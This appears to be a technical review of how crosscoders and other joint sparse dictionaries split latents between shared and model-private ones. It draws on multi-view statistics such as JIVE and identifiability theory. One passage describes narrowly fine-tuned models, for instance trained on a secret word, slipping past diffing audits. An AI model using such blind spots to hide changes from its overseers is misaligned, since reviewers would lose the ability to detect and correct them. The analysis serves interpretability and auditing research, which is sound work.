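# Capacity partitioning in sparse dictionaries trained jointly on several models

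## What it means to train one dictionary on several models

To find out what a neural network represents, researchers often train a sparse dictionary on it. The dictionary is a long list of entries, called latents, and a few of them at a time are enough to describe the network's internal state on a given input. Ideally, each latent matches one concept, such as French text or an apology. A joint dictionary uses a single list of latents for two or more networks, and researchers hope to learn from it which concepts the networks share. Capacity partitioning happens when training divides this list, so that some latents serve only one network and others serve only another. This is correct for concepts that only one network has, but it is an error when both networks have a concept and the dictionary holds a separate latent for each.

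Two kinds of research depend on getting this right. Research on universality examines whether separately trained networks learn the same concepts. Model diffing looks for differences between two models, most often an original ("base") language model and a fine-tuned version, which has had further training. Researchers hope diffing will let a safety reviewer examine only what changed, as programmers review an edit to a program without rereading all of it.

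### Activations and the sparse autoencoder

At each layer, a language model represents every token of its input (a word or a piece of one) as a list of numbers called activations, often a few thousand long. This list can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. Work on sparse dictionaries mostly assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, combine that assumption with superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. The directions then cannot all be at right angles, so they interfere with one another. Superposition works as long as only a few concepts are present on any one input.

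A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to undo the packing. Its encoder computes an activation fᵢ, zero or positive, for each latent i. Its decoder then multiplies each latent's direction dᵢ by that activation and adds up the results:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of the original activations x, and b is a constant offset. Training lowers a loss with two terms, which Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write as

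‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

The reconstruction term ‖x − x̂‖² measures how far the copy is from the original. The sparsity term, an L1 penalty, sums each latent's activation multiplied by the length of its direction, and λ sets the weight of this term. The penalty includes the length because training could otherwise shrink all the activations and lengthen all the directions to match, which would drive the penalty towards zero without changing the reconstruction.

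An L1 penalty also shrinks activations that should stay large, so many newer dictionaries instead fix the number of activations they keep. TopK keeps the k largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK keeps the n × k largest activations across a batch of n tokens, so k is only the average per token, and a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one.

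A dictionary's capacity therefore consists of two limits, the total number of latents and the number that may be active at once. At least the first limit is too low in practice. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues write that even their largest autoencoders are nowhere close to covering everything the model represents.

### The crosscoder

Comparing two models by training an autoencoder on each and then matching the latents works poorly. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) points out that two dictionaries can differ even when trained on the same data, and that matching by correlation pairs only a minority of latents. A missing match could therefore reflect a difference between the models or only a difference between the two training runs.

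Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on everything at once. They built the crosscoder first for the layers of a single model, where the same concept often persists from layer to layer, and then applied it to pairs of models. Take models A and B, which process the same text and produce activations xᴬ and xᴮ. Each latent has an encoder direction for each model, and the crosscoder adds the two contributions into one activation:

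fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᴬ · xᴬ + eᵢᴮ · xᴮ + cᵢ)

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and cᵢ is an offset. The decoder reuses this one set of activations, the code, for both models, but with a separate direction in each:

x̂ᴬ = bᴬ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴬ  and  x̂ᴮ = bᴮ + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢᴮ

The loss adds the two reconstruction errors and charges for the two decoder lengths:

‖xᴬ − x̂ᴬ‖² + ‖xᴮ − x̂ᴮ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖)

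*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) shows that a two-model crosscoder is almost an ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the two models' concatenated activations. They differ in the sparsity penalty. An ordinary autoencoder would penalize the length of the combined decoder direction, √(‖dᵢᴬ‖² + ‖dᵢᴮ‖²), whereas the crosscoder penalizes the sum of the two lengths, ‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖. Suppose a latent's decoder direction has length 1 in model A and 0.2 in model B. Setting the B part to zero lowers the crosscoder's penalty from 1.2 to 1 per unit of activation, but it lowers the autoencoder's penalty by only about 0.02. The crosscoder's penalty therefore removes small decoder directions that an ordinary autoencoder would mostly leave alone.

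The original design deliberately favours private latents, those used for one model only. Lindsey and colleagues recommend the combined length when private latents don't matter, because it gives a better trade-off between reconstruction error and the total number of active latents. People diffing models want to see private latents, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that the combined length does not produce them.

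The BatchTopK crosscoder has no penalty on length. Minder and colleagues multiply each latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder lengths and keep the n × k largest products in the batch. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking, so a token's code no longer depends on the other tokens in the batch.

### One code for all models, or one for each

In a crosscoder, each latent has one activation per input, shared by all the models. Only the latent's decoder direction can differ from model to model.

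Other joint dictionaries compute a separate code for each model and share only the list of latents. Latent 57 then has one activation in model A and another in model B, and the designer has to make it stand for the same thing in both. Universal sparse autoencoders, a 2025 design for vision models, use cross-reconstruction. At each training step, one randomly chosen model supplies the code, and each decoder has to reconstruct its own model's activations from it. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues (2025) object in *SPARC* that this still lets two models use different latents for the same input, and their design makes all models use the same set of active latents. In SharedSAE, Ognev and colleagues rescale the models' codes to equal length, add them and select the top latents of the sum, but each model keeps its own activation values. In half of the training steps, a single random model selects the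 latents instead, so that the dictionary also works later with one model alone.

In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, from November 2026, Zhu and Luo argue that earlier methods align only the positions on the list, while each model keeps its own version of every concept. This criticism also applies to crosscoders, since dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ are separate vectors. Zhu and Luo project the activations of several vision models to a common width and pass them all through the same encoder. Each latent has a trained gate between 0 and 1. A gate near 1 sends the latent to a decoder that all the models share, and a gate near 0 sends it to the individual model's own decoder. Training therefore determines which latents are shared, whereas a crosscoder's user has to decide this afterwards.

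The test for whether models share a latent depends on the design. In a crosscoder, researchers compare the lengths of the latent's decoder vectors across models. When each model has its own code, they can check whether the latent is active on the same inputs in each model, or how evenly the models use it. Ognev and colleagues measure evenness by counting how often each model selects a latent, squaring the total count and dividing by the sum of the squared counts. The result is 4 if four models select the latent equally often and 1 if only one of them selects it.

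### The first comparison of a base and a fine-tuned model

In October 2024, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model it was fine-tuned from. They compared the lengths of each latent's decoder vectors in the two models and found three clear groups of latents, with long vectors in both models, only in the base model, or only in the fine-tuned model. The two single-model groups had between four and five thousand latents each, so about 99% of the dictionary belonged to neither.

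The team also checked whether each shared latent's two decoder directions pointed the same way. Nearly all did, but a few thousand pairs had very low or negative correlation, and the team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Some private latents were easy to interpret. For example, several on the base side represented human-assistant conversations that clash with how Anthropic trains Claude to behave. Most private latents were hard to interpret, however, and the team presented the work as preliminary, like results shared at a lab meeting.

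Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) published an open replication the same month, *Open Source Replication of Anthropic's Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*, using the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Their crosscoder had 16,384 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, half general text and half chat logs. On average, 81 latents were active per token, and the reconstructions captured about 77% of the variance in the activations. The same three groups appeared, and most shared latents again had well-aligned directions. The private groups were small and unequal in size, with roughly 225 latents for the chat model and 60 for the base model, and the team did not know why.

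Histograms of decoder lengths seemed at first to show that most concepts survive fine-tuning, and to identify the few that appear or disappear. This interpretation assumes that if a latent has no decoder length in the base model, the base model lacks the corresponding concept.

### Two formulas for the relative decoder norm

The comparison of lengths goes by the name of relative decoder norm, and two formulas for it are in use. Jiralerspong and Bricken divide one length by the sum of both:

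R = ‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖)

Minder and colleagues divide the difference of the lengths by the larger one, then shift and halve the result so that it runs from 0 to 1:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖dᴬ‖ − ‖dᴮ‖) / max(‖dᴬ‖, ‖dᴮ‖))

Both formulas give 1 for a latent that exists only in model A, 0 for one that exists only in B, and 0.5 for equal lengths, but they disagree in between. If r is the shorter length divided by the longer, and model A has the longer one, the sum formula gives 1/(1 + r) and the maximum formula gives 1 − r/2. The two are easy to confuse, especially because Minder and colleagues credit their version to a note by Lindsey and colleagues, and *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) credits the other version to the same note.

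| Length in A | Length in B | Sum formula | Maximum formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

So a threshold from one paper cannot be used unchanged in another that uses a different formula. Minder and colleagues call a latent private if its score is at least 0.9 or at most 0.1, and shared if its score is between 0.4 and 0.6. Under their formula, a latent is private if its shorter direction is at most a fifth as long as its longer one. Under the sum formula, the same cut-offs require at most a ninth, so a latent with lengths 1 and 0.2 scores 0.83 and is no longer private. A latent with lengths 1 and 0.7 counts as shared under the sum formula (0.59) but not under theirs (0.65).

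The choice of formula can change whether a latent passes a cut-off. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, two chat models from different companies, the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had an average score of 0.888 on the sum formula. A latent with that score would miss a cut-off of 0.9, but it would score about 0.94 on the maximum formula and pass.

Minder and colleagues note that the chat version of Gemma has larger activations overall, which shifts the whole distribution towards the chat side, so even fully shared concepts do not score 0.5. For three or more models, Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, use each model's share of the total decoder length, with a correction for models of different width. A latent that three models use equally then scores a third for each. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms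 in Language Models* (2026) avoids fixed thresholds and fits the boundaries between groups to the scores themselves, which accounts for differences in scale. A harder problem is that decoder lengths describe the dictionary, which can misrepresent the models. *ChronoLens* (2026), a study of language change, warns that decoder norms can overstate how specific a latent is, for instance when training splits one shared mechanism across several latents.

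### Three errors

A jointly trained dictionary can store a concept common to two models as two latents, each private to one model. For example, suppose both models represent apologies, each with a direction of length 1, and the right activation on some sentence is 3. One shared latent reconstructs both models with an L1 penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6. Two latents with activation 3, one with a direction only in model A and the other only in model B, give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, 3 × (1 + 0) + 3 × (0 + 1) = 6. Minder and colleagues analyze the general case and call it latent decoupling. The relative decoder norms of the two latents are 1 and 0, the most extreme values possible, so each latent is falsely labeled as private to one model. The same team describes a second way to get a false private latent, in which the penalty shrinks one model's direction to zero. A dictionary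 with one code per model can also split a common concept if model A uses latent 12 for apologies and model B uses latent 57.

For someone studying universality, each such pair removes a concept from the shared set and adds a latent to each model's private set, so the models look less alike than they are. Someone looking for differences could mistake either latent for a real one, because it may have a perfectly clear meaning. The Gemma replication contains a pair that may be an example. Kissane and colleagues describe a latent private to the base model that seems to activate when the assistant starts to answer an instruction, and another, private to the chat model, that activates at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer. They suggest that fine-tuning may delete old representations of the assistant and replace them. However, one concept split into two latents would look much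 the same, and decoder lengths alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

When a dictionary selects latents by their total score across models, a latent can count as active in a model where it scores close to zero. Suppose there is one place left to fill. Latent 7 scores 0.9 in model A and 0.05 in model B, and latent 8 scores 0.4 in both. The totals are 0.95 and 0.80, so latent 7 gets the place and counts as active in both models, although selection based on model B's scores alone would have picked latent 8. Ognev and colleagues warn that joint selection makes models activate latents together by construction, and they repeat their measurements with latents selected separately for each model.

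Crosscoders have their own versions of this error. Yu and colleagues observe that a crosscoder's single code cannot show which model makes a latent active. A latent might stand for a concept that both models apply to medical questions but only the fine-tuned one applies to legal questions. Its decoder lengths could be nearly equal, and the label "shared" would hide the change. Equal lengths also do not show that the directions match, so the few thousand misaligned latents in the Claude comparison were placed in the shared group. The team could check the directions in that case because a fine-tuned model starts with the same coordinates as its base. Directions from unrelated architectures lie in different spaces, so comparing their angles directly is meaningless.

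This error inflates claims of universality because counts of shared latents will include these. It also hides one of the more likely effects of fine-tuning, which is that the model uses an existing concept in a new way.

Shared latents can crowd out a latent that represents a real difference between models. Minder and colleagues illustrate this for a BatchTopK crosscoder with two candidate latents. One represents something common to both models and lowers the reconstruction error by 0.6 in each, or 1.2 in total. The other represents something only the fine-tuned model has and lowers the error by 1.0 there and by nothing in the base model. If there is room for only one, training favors the common latent, even though the other is more useful to the fine-tuned model. An L1 penalty does not remove this bias. As Mishra-Sharma and colleagues explain, a shared latent incurs the penalty twice but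 also provides the benefit twice, so whenever a latent's benefit exceeds its penalty, the shared one brings double the net gain.

The bias is worst for small changes. Kassem and colleagues study models that were fine-tuned narrowly, for example on a false fact or a secret word. Such fine-tuning changes the activations rarely and slightly but can change behaviour a lot. They found that the active places kept going to shared latents. The person running the comparison would therefore see a dictionary full of shared latents and no sign of anything new. A universality study would report close agreement, and an audit would pass a model that it should have stopped.

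Removing the bias towards shared latents also lets in more false private ones. When Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active latents, the crosscoder produced more private latents, as expected. But the additional ones suffered more from decoupling, and the number that passed their tests for being truly specific to the chat model did not rise. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a similar tradeoff with a crosscoder that reserves latents for each model in advance. On synthetic data, it found more of the real differences but usually raised more false alarms. They argue that an auditor should accept this because missing a difference is worse than flagging too many.

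## Shared and private components in multi-view statistics

Statisticians studied a version of this problem well before anyone trained a sparse dictionary on two models. They often have several kinds of measurement, or views, of the same samples, such as gene activity and protein levels in the same tumours, and want to separate the variation common to all the views from the variation specific to one. For a joint dictionary, the samples are tokens and each model's activations are a view. The statistical methods are mostly linear and use few components, so one can work out exactly when the data determine the split.

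### The JIVE model

Much of this work builds on JIVE, which Lock, Hoadley and colleagues (2011) presented in *Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE) for integrated analysis*. They had 234 samples of a brain tumour. One view held the activity of 23,293 genes and the other held the levels of 534 microRNAs, short molecules that regulate genes. Each view i is a matrix Xᵢ with a column for every sample and a row for every variable. JIVE subtracts the mean from each row and scales the matrices to the same total sum of squares. Otherwise the gene matrix, with over 40 times as many rows, would dominate the fit. Each view is then a sum of three terms:

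Xᵢ = Jᵢ + Aᵢ + εᵢ

Jᵢ is the joint part, Aᵢ the individual part and εᵢ the noise. The joint and individual parts each consist of a few components:

Jᵢ = Uᵢ S  and  Aᵢ = Wᵢ Sᵢ

S holds the joint scores, which give the strength of each joint component in each sample and are the same for every view. Uᵢ holds the loadings, which describe how each joint component appears in the variables of view i. In a crosscoder, the code takes the place of S and each model's decoder directions take the place of Uᵢ. The individual part for view i has its own scores Sᵢ and loadings Wᵢ. The joint rank r is the number of joint components, and the individual rank rᵢ is the number of individual components in view i.

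JIVE also requires J Aᵢᵀ = 0, where J is all the joint parts stacked, so joint patterns are uncorrelated with individual ones across samples. The individual patterns of different views may still correlate. Li and Lyu (2026) point out in *Spectral Joint Subspace Estimation for Heterogeneous Multi-View Data* that the requirement does not reduce generality, because one can always rewrite a decomposition to satisfy it.

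For given ranks, the fitting procedure alternates between two steps to reduce the squared error. The first step subtracts the current individual parts from the views, stacks the results into one tall matrix and keeps the r largest patterns from its singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns in order of size. These patterns form the joint part. The second step subtracts the joint part from each view and keeps the rᵢ largest patterns of the remainder as that view's individual part. The error never rises, but the procedure can settle on a solution that is not the best one.

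The ranks can't be chosen by how well the model fits, because adding components never makes the fit worse. Lock and colleagues chose them with a permutation test, which compares the structure in the data with the structure in shuffled data. This gave 5 joint components, 33 for the genes alone and 13 for the microRNAs alone. The joint part explained only 14% of the variation in the gene data, against 58% for the individual part, yet it separated the known tumour subtypes better than either full data set did.

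### A two-view example

*Prediction with Dimension Reduction of Multiple Molecular Data Sources for Patient Survival* (2017) describes JIVE as a compromise between two extremes, one analysis of all the views stacked together and a separate analysis of each. A small example shows why the data alone may not choose between them. Take four samples and three factors that are uncorrelated with one another:

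z = (1, 1, −1, −1)

a = (1, −1, 1, −1)

b = (1, −1, −1, 1)

View A has two variables, z + a and z − a. View B also has two, z + b and z − b. The common factor is therefore z, while a belongs to view A and b to view B. There is no noise. At least four choices of ranks reconstruct both views perfectly:

| Fit | Joint components | Only in A | Only in B | Total | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All private | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
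| All joint | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| One private factor counted as joint | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Correct split | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The all-private fit stores z twice, once for each view, as a decoupled dictionary stores a shared concept as two private latents. A preference for the smallest total would rule out this fit but would not distinguish between the other three.

In the all-joint fit, zero loadings in view A identify b as private only if the fit uses a and b themselves as components. It could equally use p = (a + b)/2 and q = (a − b)/2 and still reconstruct the data perfectly. Since a = p + q and b = p − q, both views would then need both components, and neither component would look private.

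Even with the correct ranks, the decomposition is not unique. In view A, suppose the individual score is a + z instead of a, with loadings 1 and −1 on the two variables, and the common factor z has loadings 0 and 2. The fit still reproduces the first variable as a + z and the second as −(a + z) + 2z = z − a. But the zero loading makes it look as if the common factor does not contribute to the first variable. JIVE's orthogonality condition excludes this fit because a + z correlates with z.

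Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2017), in *Angle-based joint and individual variation explained*, prove that the split is unique under conditions on each view's score space, which contains every pattern across samples that one can make by adding multiples of the view's rows:

- Every joint pattern lies in the score space of every view.
- Every individual pattern is orthogonal to the joint ones.
- No pattern, apart from zero, lies in the individual parts of all the views.

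Together these conditions force the joint part to be the intersection of the score spaces. In the example, view A's score space contains the combinations of z and a, and view B's contains the combinations of z and b, so they share only the multiples of z. The all-joint fit fails because b is not a combination of the rows of view A. The all-private fit satisfies the orthogonality condition because it has no joint part, but it fails because z appears in both individual parts.

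With more than two views, an "individual" component may still be shared by some of them. Feng and colleagues analyzed four kinds of data on 616 breast tumours and found one pattern common to all four. Another pattern was present in all but the mutation data, so the method left it in three separate individual parts, and they found it by running the method again on those parts. Similarly, if the user of a joint dictionary for several models counts everything outside the universally shared set as private, that count may include features that some of the models share.

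### Principal angles and wrong ranks

With noise, score spaces never overlap exactly. The angle-based method of Feng and colleagues therefore looks for directions that are close together. It first runs an SVD on each view and keeps the largest patterns, then discards their sizes so that each score space has a basis of perpendicular unit vectors. It stacks these bases and runs a second SVD. For two views, each of the leading singular values σ gives a principal angle:

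φ = arccos(σ² − 1)

The smallest principal angle is the smallest possible angle between a pattern in one space and a pattern in the other. The next is the smallest angle among the remaining directions, and so on. In the example, z gives σ² = 2 and an angle of 0°, while a and b are perpendicular and give σ² = 1 and an angle of 90°.

An angle counts as joint only if it is below two cut-offs. The first is the 5th percentile of the smallest angle between simulated random spaces of the same size. The second, the Wedin bound, is an estimate, from perturbation theory, of how far noise could have turned two copies of the same pattern apart.

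Now suppose a and b have a correlation of 0.71, or an angle of 45° between them. They are still different factors, and without noise the score spaces still share only z. But a single component halfway between a and b is 22.5° from each, so it captures cos² 22.5°, or 85%, of the variation in each. A fit with too few components therefore loses little by merging a and b into one falsely shared component.

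Feng and colleagues tested this case on simulated data with one joint component, one individual component in the first view and two in the second, where the closest individual patterns were 45° apart. With ranks from its permutation test, the original JIVE classified the first view's individual component as joint. With ranks from another standard criterion, it missed the joint component. When the team supplied the correct ranks, JIVE found the correct split.

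The angle-based method's result also depends on how many patterns it keeps from each view. With the correct numbers, 2 and 3, it found the joint component and rejected the 45° pair. With 2 and 2, it found no joint component, because about 80% of the common signal in the second view was in that view's third-largest pattern. With 3 and 3, the Wedin bound became so loose that the method could accept the 45° pair as joint.

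In real data, too, the number of joint components found depends on how many patterns the analysis keeps from each view. For Spanish death rates from 1908 to 2002, with men and women as the two views, the method found no joint component when it kept one pattern from each view, and one joint component when it kept two. Keeping a third pattern for men produced a second joint component, which the team linked to road deaths. So anyone who reports how much two views share should also report how many patterns the analysis kept from each.

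Discarding the sizes of the patterns also protects against mistaking strong individual variation for joint variation, which Li and Lyu explain can happen in a direct SVD of the stacked data. However, giving every view equal weight lets a noisy view count as much as a clean one. In a simulation where one view's signal was 100 times stronger, their weighted method gave the weaker view a weight of only 0.00005 but still did better than using the strong view alone.

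Adding views does not always solve the problem either. In 2025, Yang and Ma found that when signals are weak, their bound on the method's error contains a term that does not shrink as views are added. Li and Lyu show that this part of the error averages out if the overlaps between joint and individual loadings have random signs across views. If most of the overlaps have the same sign, it can persist no matter how many views are added.

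### Sparse and neural versions

In 2010, Jia, Salzmann and Darrell, in *Factorized Latent Spaces with Structured Sparsity*, proposed a method very close to a crosscoder. It has one code α for all views and a dictionary D⁽ᵛ⁾ for each view v, and it minimizes

(1/N) Σᵥ ‖X⁽ᵛ⁾ − D⁽ᵛ⁾α‖² + λ Σᵥ ψ(D⁽ᵛ⁾ᵀ) + γ ψ(α)

where N is the number of samples. The function ψ takes the largest absolute value in each row and adds these up. Applied to the transposed dictionary, it charges for each latent's largest entry in each view, which encourages training to set a latent's whole direction to zero in views that do not need it. A latent is private if only one view still has a direction for it.

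Jia and colleagues state that this dictionary penalty does not guarantee sharing, because a large enough dictionary can represent the same information several times. They added the last term, γψ(α), to prevent this duplication. It penalizes each latent's largest activation over the whole data set, so two copies of a concept incur twice the penalty of one. A crosscoder's L1 penalty does not favor sharing in this way.

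The test used two 20-dimensional views made from one shared sine wave, one private wave per view, random noise and a weak disturbance common to both. Training started from a deliberately redundant code, made by joining the results of separate and combined analyses, and ended with exactly three latents, one shared and one private to each view. Canonical correlation analysis, an older method that finds maximally correlated directions, recovered the shared wave but also the common disturbance. The result is encouraging, but three signals in 20 dimensions are far from the superposition that a language-model dictionary must handle.

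Neural versions replace the linear loadings with encoders and decoders. *Domain Separation Networks* (Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues, 2016) trains a classifier on one kind of image, such as computer-generated digits, with the aim that it also work on another, such as photographed house numbers. The network has one shared encoder, a private encoder for each kind of image, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from the sum of the shared and private codes. Training adds two terms to the reconstruction and classification losses. The difference loss, ‖H꜀ᵀHₚ‖², where the rows of H꜀ and Hₚ are the shared and private codes of each image, is a soft version of JIVE's orthogonality condition. The similarity loss makes the shared codes from the two kinds of image hard to tell apart.

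When the team removed the difference loss, accuracy fell on all four tasks tested, for example from 83.2% to 80.3% on handwritten digits with photographic backgrounds. The loss therefore helped classification, but classification accuracy does not measure whether the split was correct. *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018) argues that orthogonality may be too weak to remove redundancy. For instance, if a shared factor takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, it is uncorrelated with its square but determines it completely. A private code could hold the square and still satisfy the orthogonality condition.

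One version of the similarity loss also has a gap, because it compares only the overall distributions of the shared codes. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) adapts this version to paired data and notes that it does not force the codes of a pair to be identical. In the two-view example, view A could use z as its shared code and view B could use b. Both take the values 1 and −1 equally often, so the distributions match although the factors are unrelated. People comparing language models can avoid this problem by comparing codes token by token, since both models process the same tokens.

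Drexler, Risk and colleagues (2025), in *DeepJIVE*, use paired data and try three ways to make the joint codes agree:

- A penalty on the differences between the views' joint codes.
- Reconstruction of each view from every other view's joint code, which is the same idea as cross-reconstruction in universal sparse autoencoders.
- A merged encoder that computes one joint code from all the views, as a crosscoder does. This one needs every view to be present when it is used.

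To keep the private codes separate from the joint code, they train a small network to predict each private code from the joint one and penalize whatever it can predict. They allow this network to be a single linear layer, but then it misses nonlinear copies, such as a private code that is the square of the joint one. They also warn that too low a joint rank pushes shared information into the private codes, while too high a rank pushes private information into the joint code.

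Whether an orthogonality condition stops private components from duplicating joint ones depends on how orthogonality is defined. *Attention-Based Variational Framework for Joint and Individual Components Learning* (Zhang, Liu and Zhang, 2026) splits data on brain structure and brain activity from 1,065 people into joint and private components. It encourages each person's average joint and private code vectors to be perpendicular. But a joint code (z, 0) and a private code (0, z) are perpendicular for every person and contain the same information. JIVE's condition would detect this duplication because it compares patterns across samples.

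Vo, Martínez-García and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, yet distinct*, call the two errors shared-to-private and private-to-shared leakage, and note that reconstruction alone does not keep shared information out of private codes. They average the views' shared codes into one anchor and train a decoder to reconstruct each view as well as possible from the anchor alone. The private code then only has to supply what the anchor lacks. This objective favors putting common information in the shared part first.

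When the budget is limited, the shared and private parts also compete for it. *JIVEAdapter* (Abdali and Cameron, 2026) fine-tunes one language model for several tasks by adding a joint weight update and an individual update for each task. It gives the joint update its own rank budget so that many task-specific updates cannot use up the rank it needs. Within the two budgets, it either prunes the least important components during training or estimates the ranks beforehand with a permutation test like JIVE's. It also removes from each individual update any part that overlaps with the joint one. Separate budgets prevent one part from taking the other's capacity, but their sizes then influence how much the method counts as shared.

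### What the identifiability theorems assume

An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which the data determine the hidden factors, up to harmless changes such as reordering. For linear mixtures, *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (2024) restates a 2023 theorem by Sturma and colleagues. The theorem requires each view to be an invertible linear mixture of statistically independent factors, at most one of which is Gaussian. The factors in a view must also have different distributions, even after sign flips, so that a shared factor can be recognized by its distribution. The two-view example violates this condition because z, a and b all have the same distribution.

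Lyu, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Latent Correlation-Based Multiview Learning and Self-Supervision*, allow nonlinear mixtures. Their views are

x⁽¹⁾ = g₁(z, c₁)  and  x⁽²⁾ = g₂(z, c₂)

where z is the shared part and c₁ and c₂ are private. They assume that g₁ and g₂ are smooth and invertible, that z, c₁ and c₂ are independent of one another, and that one knows the number of dimensions in each part. The encoders must be invertible as well, and the theorems are for unlimited data. If training then makes the shared codes of paired samples agree as closely as possible, each shared code is an invertible function of z. It contains all of z and nothing else.

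Lyu and colleagues prove that each private code contains exactly its own private part, cᵢ, if training also makes the code independent of the shared code. Without this constraint, the shared code is still correct, but the private code may also contain the shared information.

These results identify whole blocks of factors, a property called block-identifiability. A correct shared block could still mix French text and apologies in every coordinate, so it would not provide one latent per concept. *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves such a result for two views, each with its own private factors and mixing function. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) considers any subset of several views and defines its shared block as the factors that influence every view in the subset. To identify single factors, *Identifiable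 Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* (2026) also has to assume that the causal structure is sparse, which is different from the sparsity of a dictionary's code.

### Why the guarantees do not cover sparse dictionaries

An overcomplete dictionary has more latents than the activations have dimensions, which breaks the conditions on ranks and invertibility. If the two-view example is changed so that view A measures only z + a and view B only z + b, each view packs two factors into one dimension. The score spaces are then two lines at an angle of 60° that meet only at zero. The views have nothing in common under the angle-based definition, although both contain z. Language models are routinely in this position because of superposition. Sparsity can sometimes make it possible to recover more factors than there are dimensions, but that requires a separate proof,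 which none of these theorems provides.

Independence is also unrealistic. A chat model might have a private concept for refusing a request that is active mainly when a concept for dangerous requests, shared with the base model, is active. JIVE would assign to the joint part whatever in the refusal pattern is linearly predictable from the shared concept. Exact orthogonality would be even stricter if applied directly to a dictionary's activations. These are never negative, so two latents could be orthogonal only if they were never active on the same token.

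Several theorems also assume continuous factors, whereas most latents are exactly zero on most tokens. They require the shared factors to have the same values in every view, but fine-tuning can change when a model uses a concept and how strongly. Nobody knows how many shared and private concepts a language model has, so researchers have to choose the dictionary's size. As Jia and colleagues warned, too large a size leaves room for duplicates.

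The theorems by Lyu and colleagues apply to training that rewards agreement between views and enforces independence between shared and private codes. A crosscoder's shared latents agree across models automatically, because both models use the same code, but no term in the loss requires a shared concept to have a shared latent. Reconstruction error does not distinguish between the fits in the two-view example, so which one a crosscoder learns depends on the sparsity rule, the available capacity and the course of training.

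## When the training loss makes splitting cheap

Suppose models A and B both represent a concept, with strength 1 in each model on every token where it appears. One shared latent and two private ones reconstruct the activations equally well, so the choice between them depends on the sparsity rule and on how much room the dictionary has.

### The price of one latent and of two

| What the rule counts | One shared latent | Two private latents |
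|---|---|---|
| Summed L1 penalty, per unit of activation | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Penalty on the combined length, per unit of activation | √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.41 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Active places under BatchTopK | 1 | 2 |
| Active places if each model has its own budget | 1 in each model | 1 in each model |
| Dictionary entries | 1 | 2 |

As in the earlier example of the apology latents, the summed L1 penalty is the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones, whatever the concept's strength in each model. If the strength is 1 in model A and r in model B, the penalty is 1 + r in both cases. A penalty on the combined length is √(1 + r²) for the shared latent, which is always less than the 1 + r for two separate latents. It is 29% lower when the strengths are equal and 15% lower when r is 0.2.

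The same arithmetic applies to dictionaries that compute a separate code for each source. *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders* (Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli, 2026) adds a group-sparse penalty, which sums √(zᵢ² + wᵢ²) over all latents i, where zᵢ and wᵢ are the latent's activations in the two codes. A concept that activates the same latent with strength 1 in both codes adds 1.41 to the penalty, while one that activates a different latent in each code, also with strength 1, adds 2.

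Training changes a dictionary in small steps, so the loss on the way from two latents to one also matters. Suppose latent p has a direction only in A and latent q only in B, and the B direction gradually moves from q to p. When a fraction t has moved, p has lengths 1 and t, and q has lengths 0 and 1 − t. The reconstruction stays the same throughout, and so does the summed penalty, (1 + t) + (1 − t) = 2, so nothing pushes the two latents together. The combined-length penalty is √(1 + t²) + 1 − t, which falls from 2 to 1.90 at t = 0.1 and to 1.62 at t = 0.5, so it favors merging from the first step. Under BatchTopK, pressure to merge comes only from competition, when q's score falls too low to be selected in the batch. A private pair that forms early could therefore last a long time, even though one latent would give the same reconstruction with fewer places.

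The table also suggests why decoupling got worse when Minder and colleagues gave each model its own budget of active latents. A shared latent then takes a place in both budgets, and a private pair takes one place in each, so the two tie again. They also tried ranking latents by combined length within a single budget, but this did not help. It changes which latents are selected, but a private pair still takes two places.

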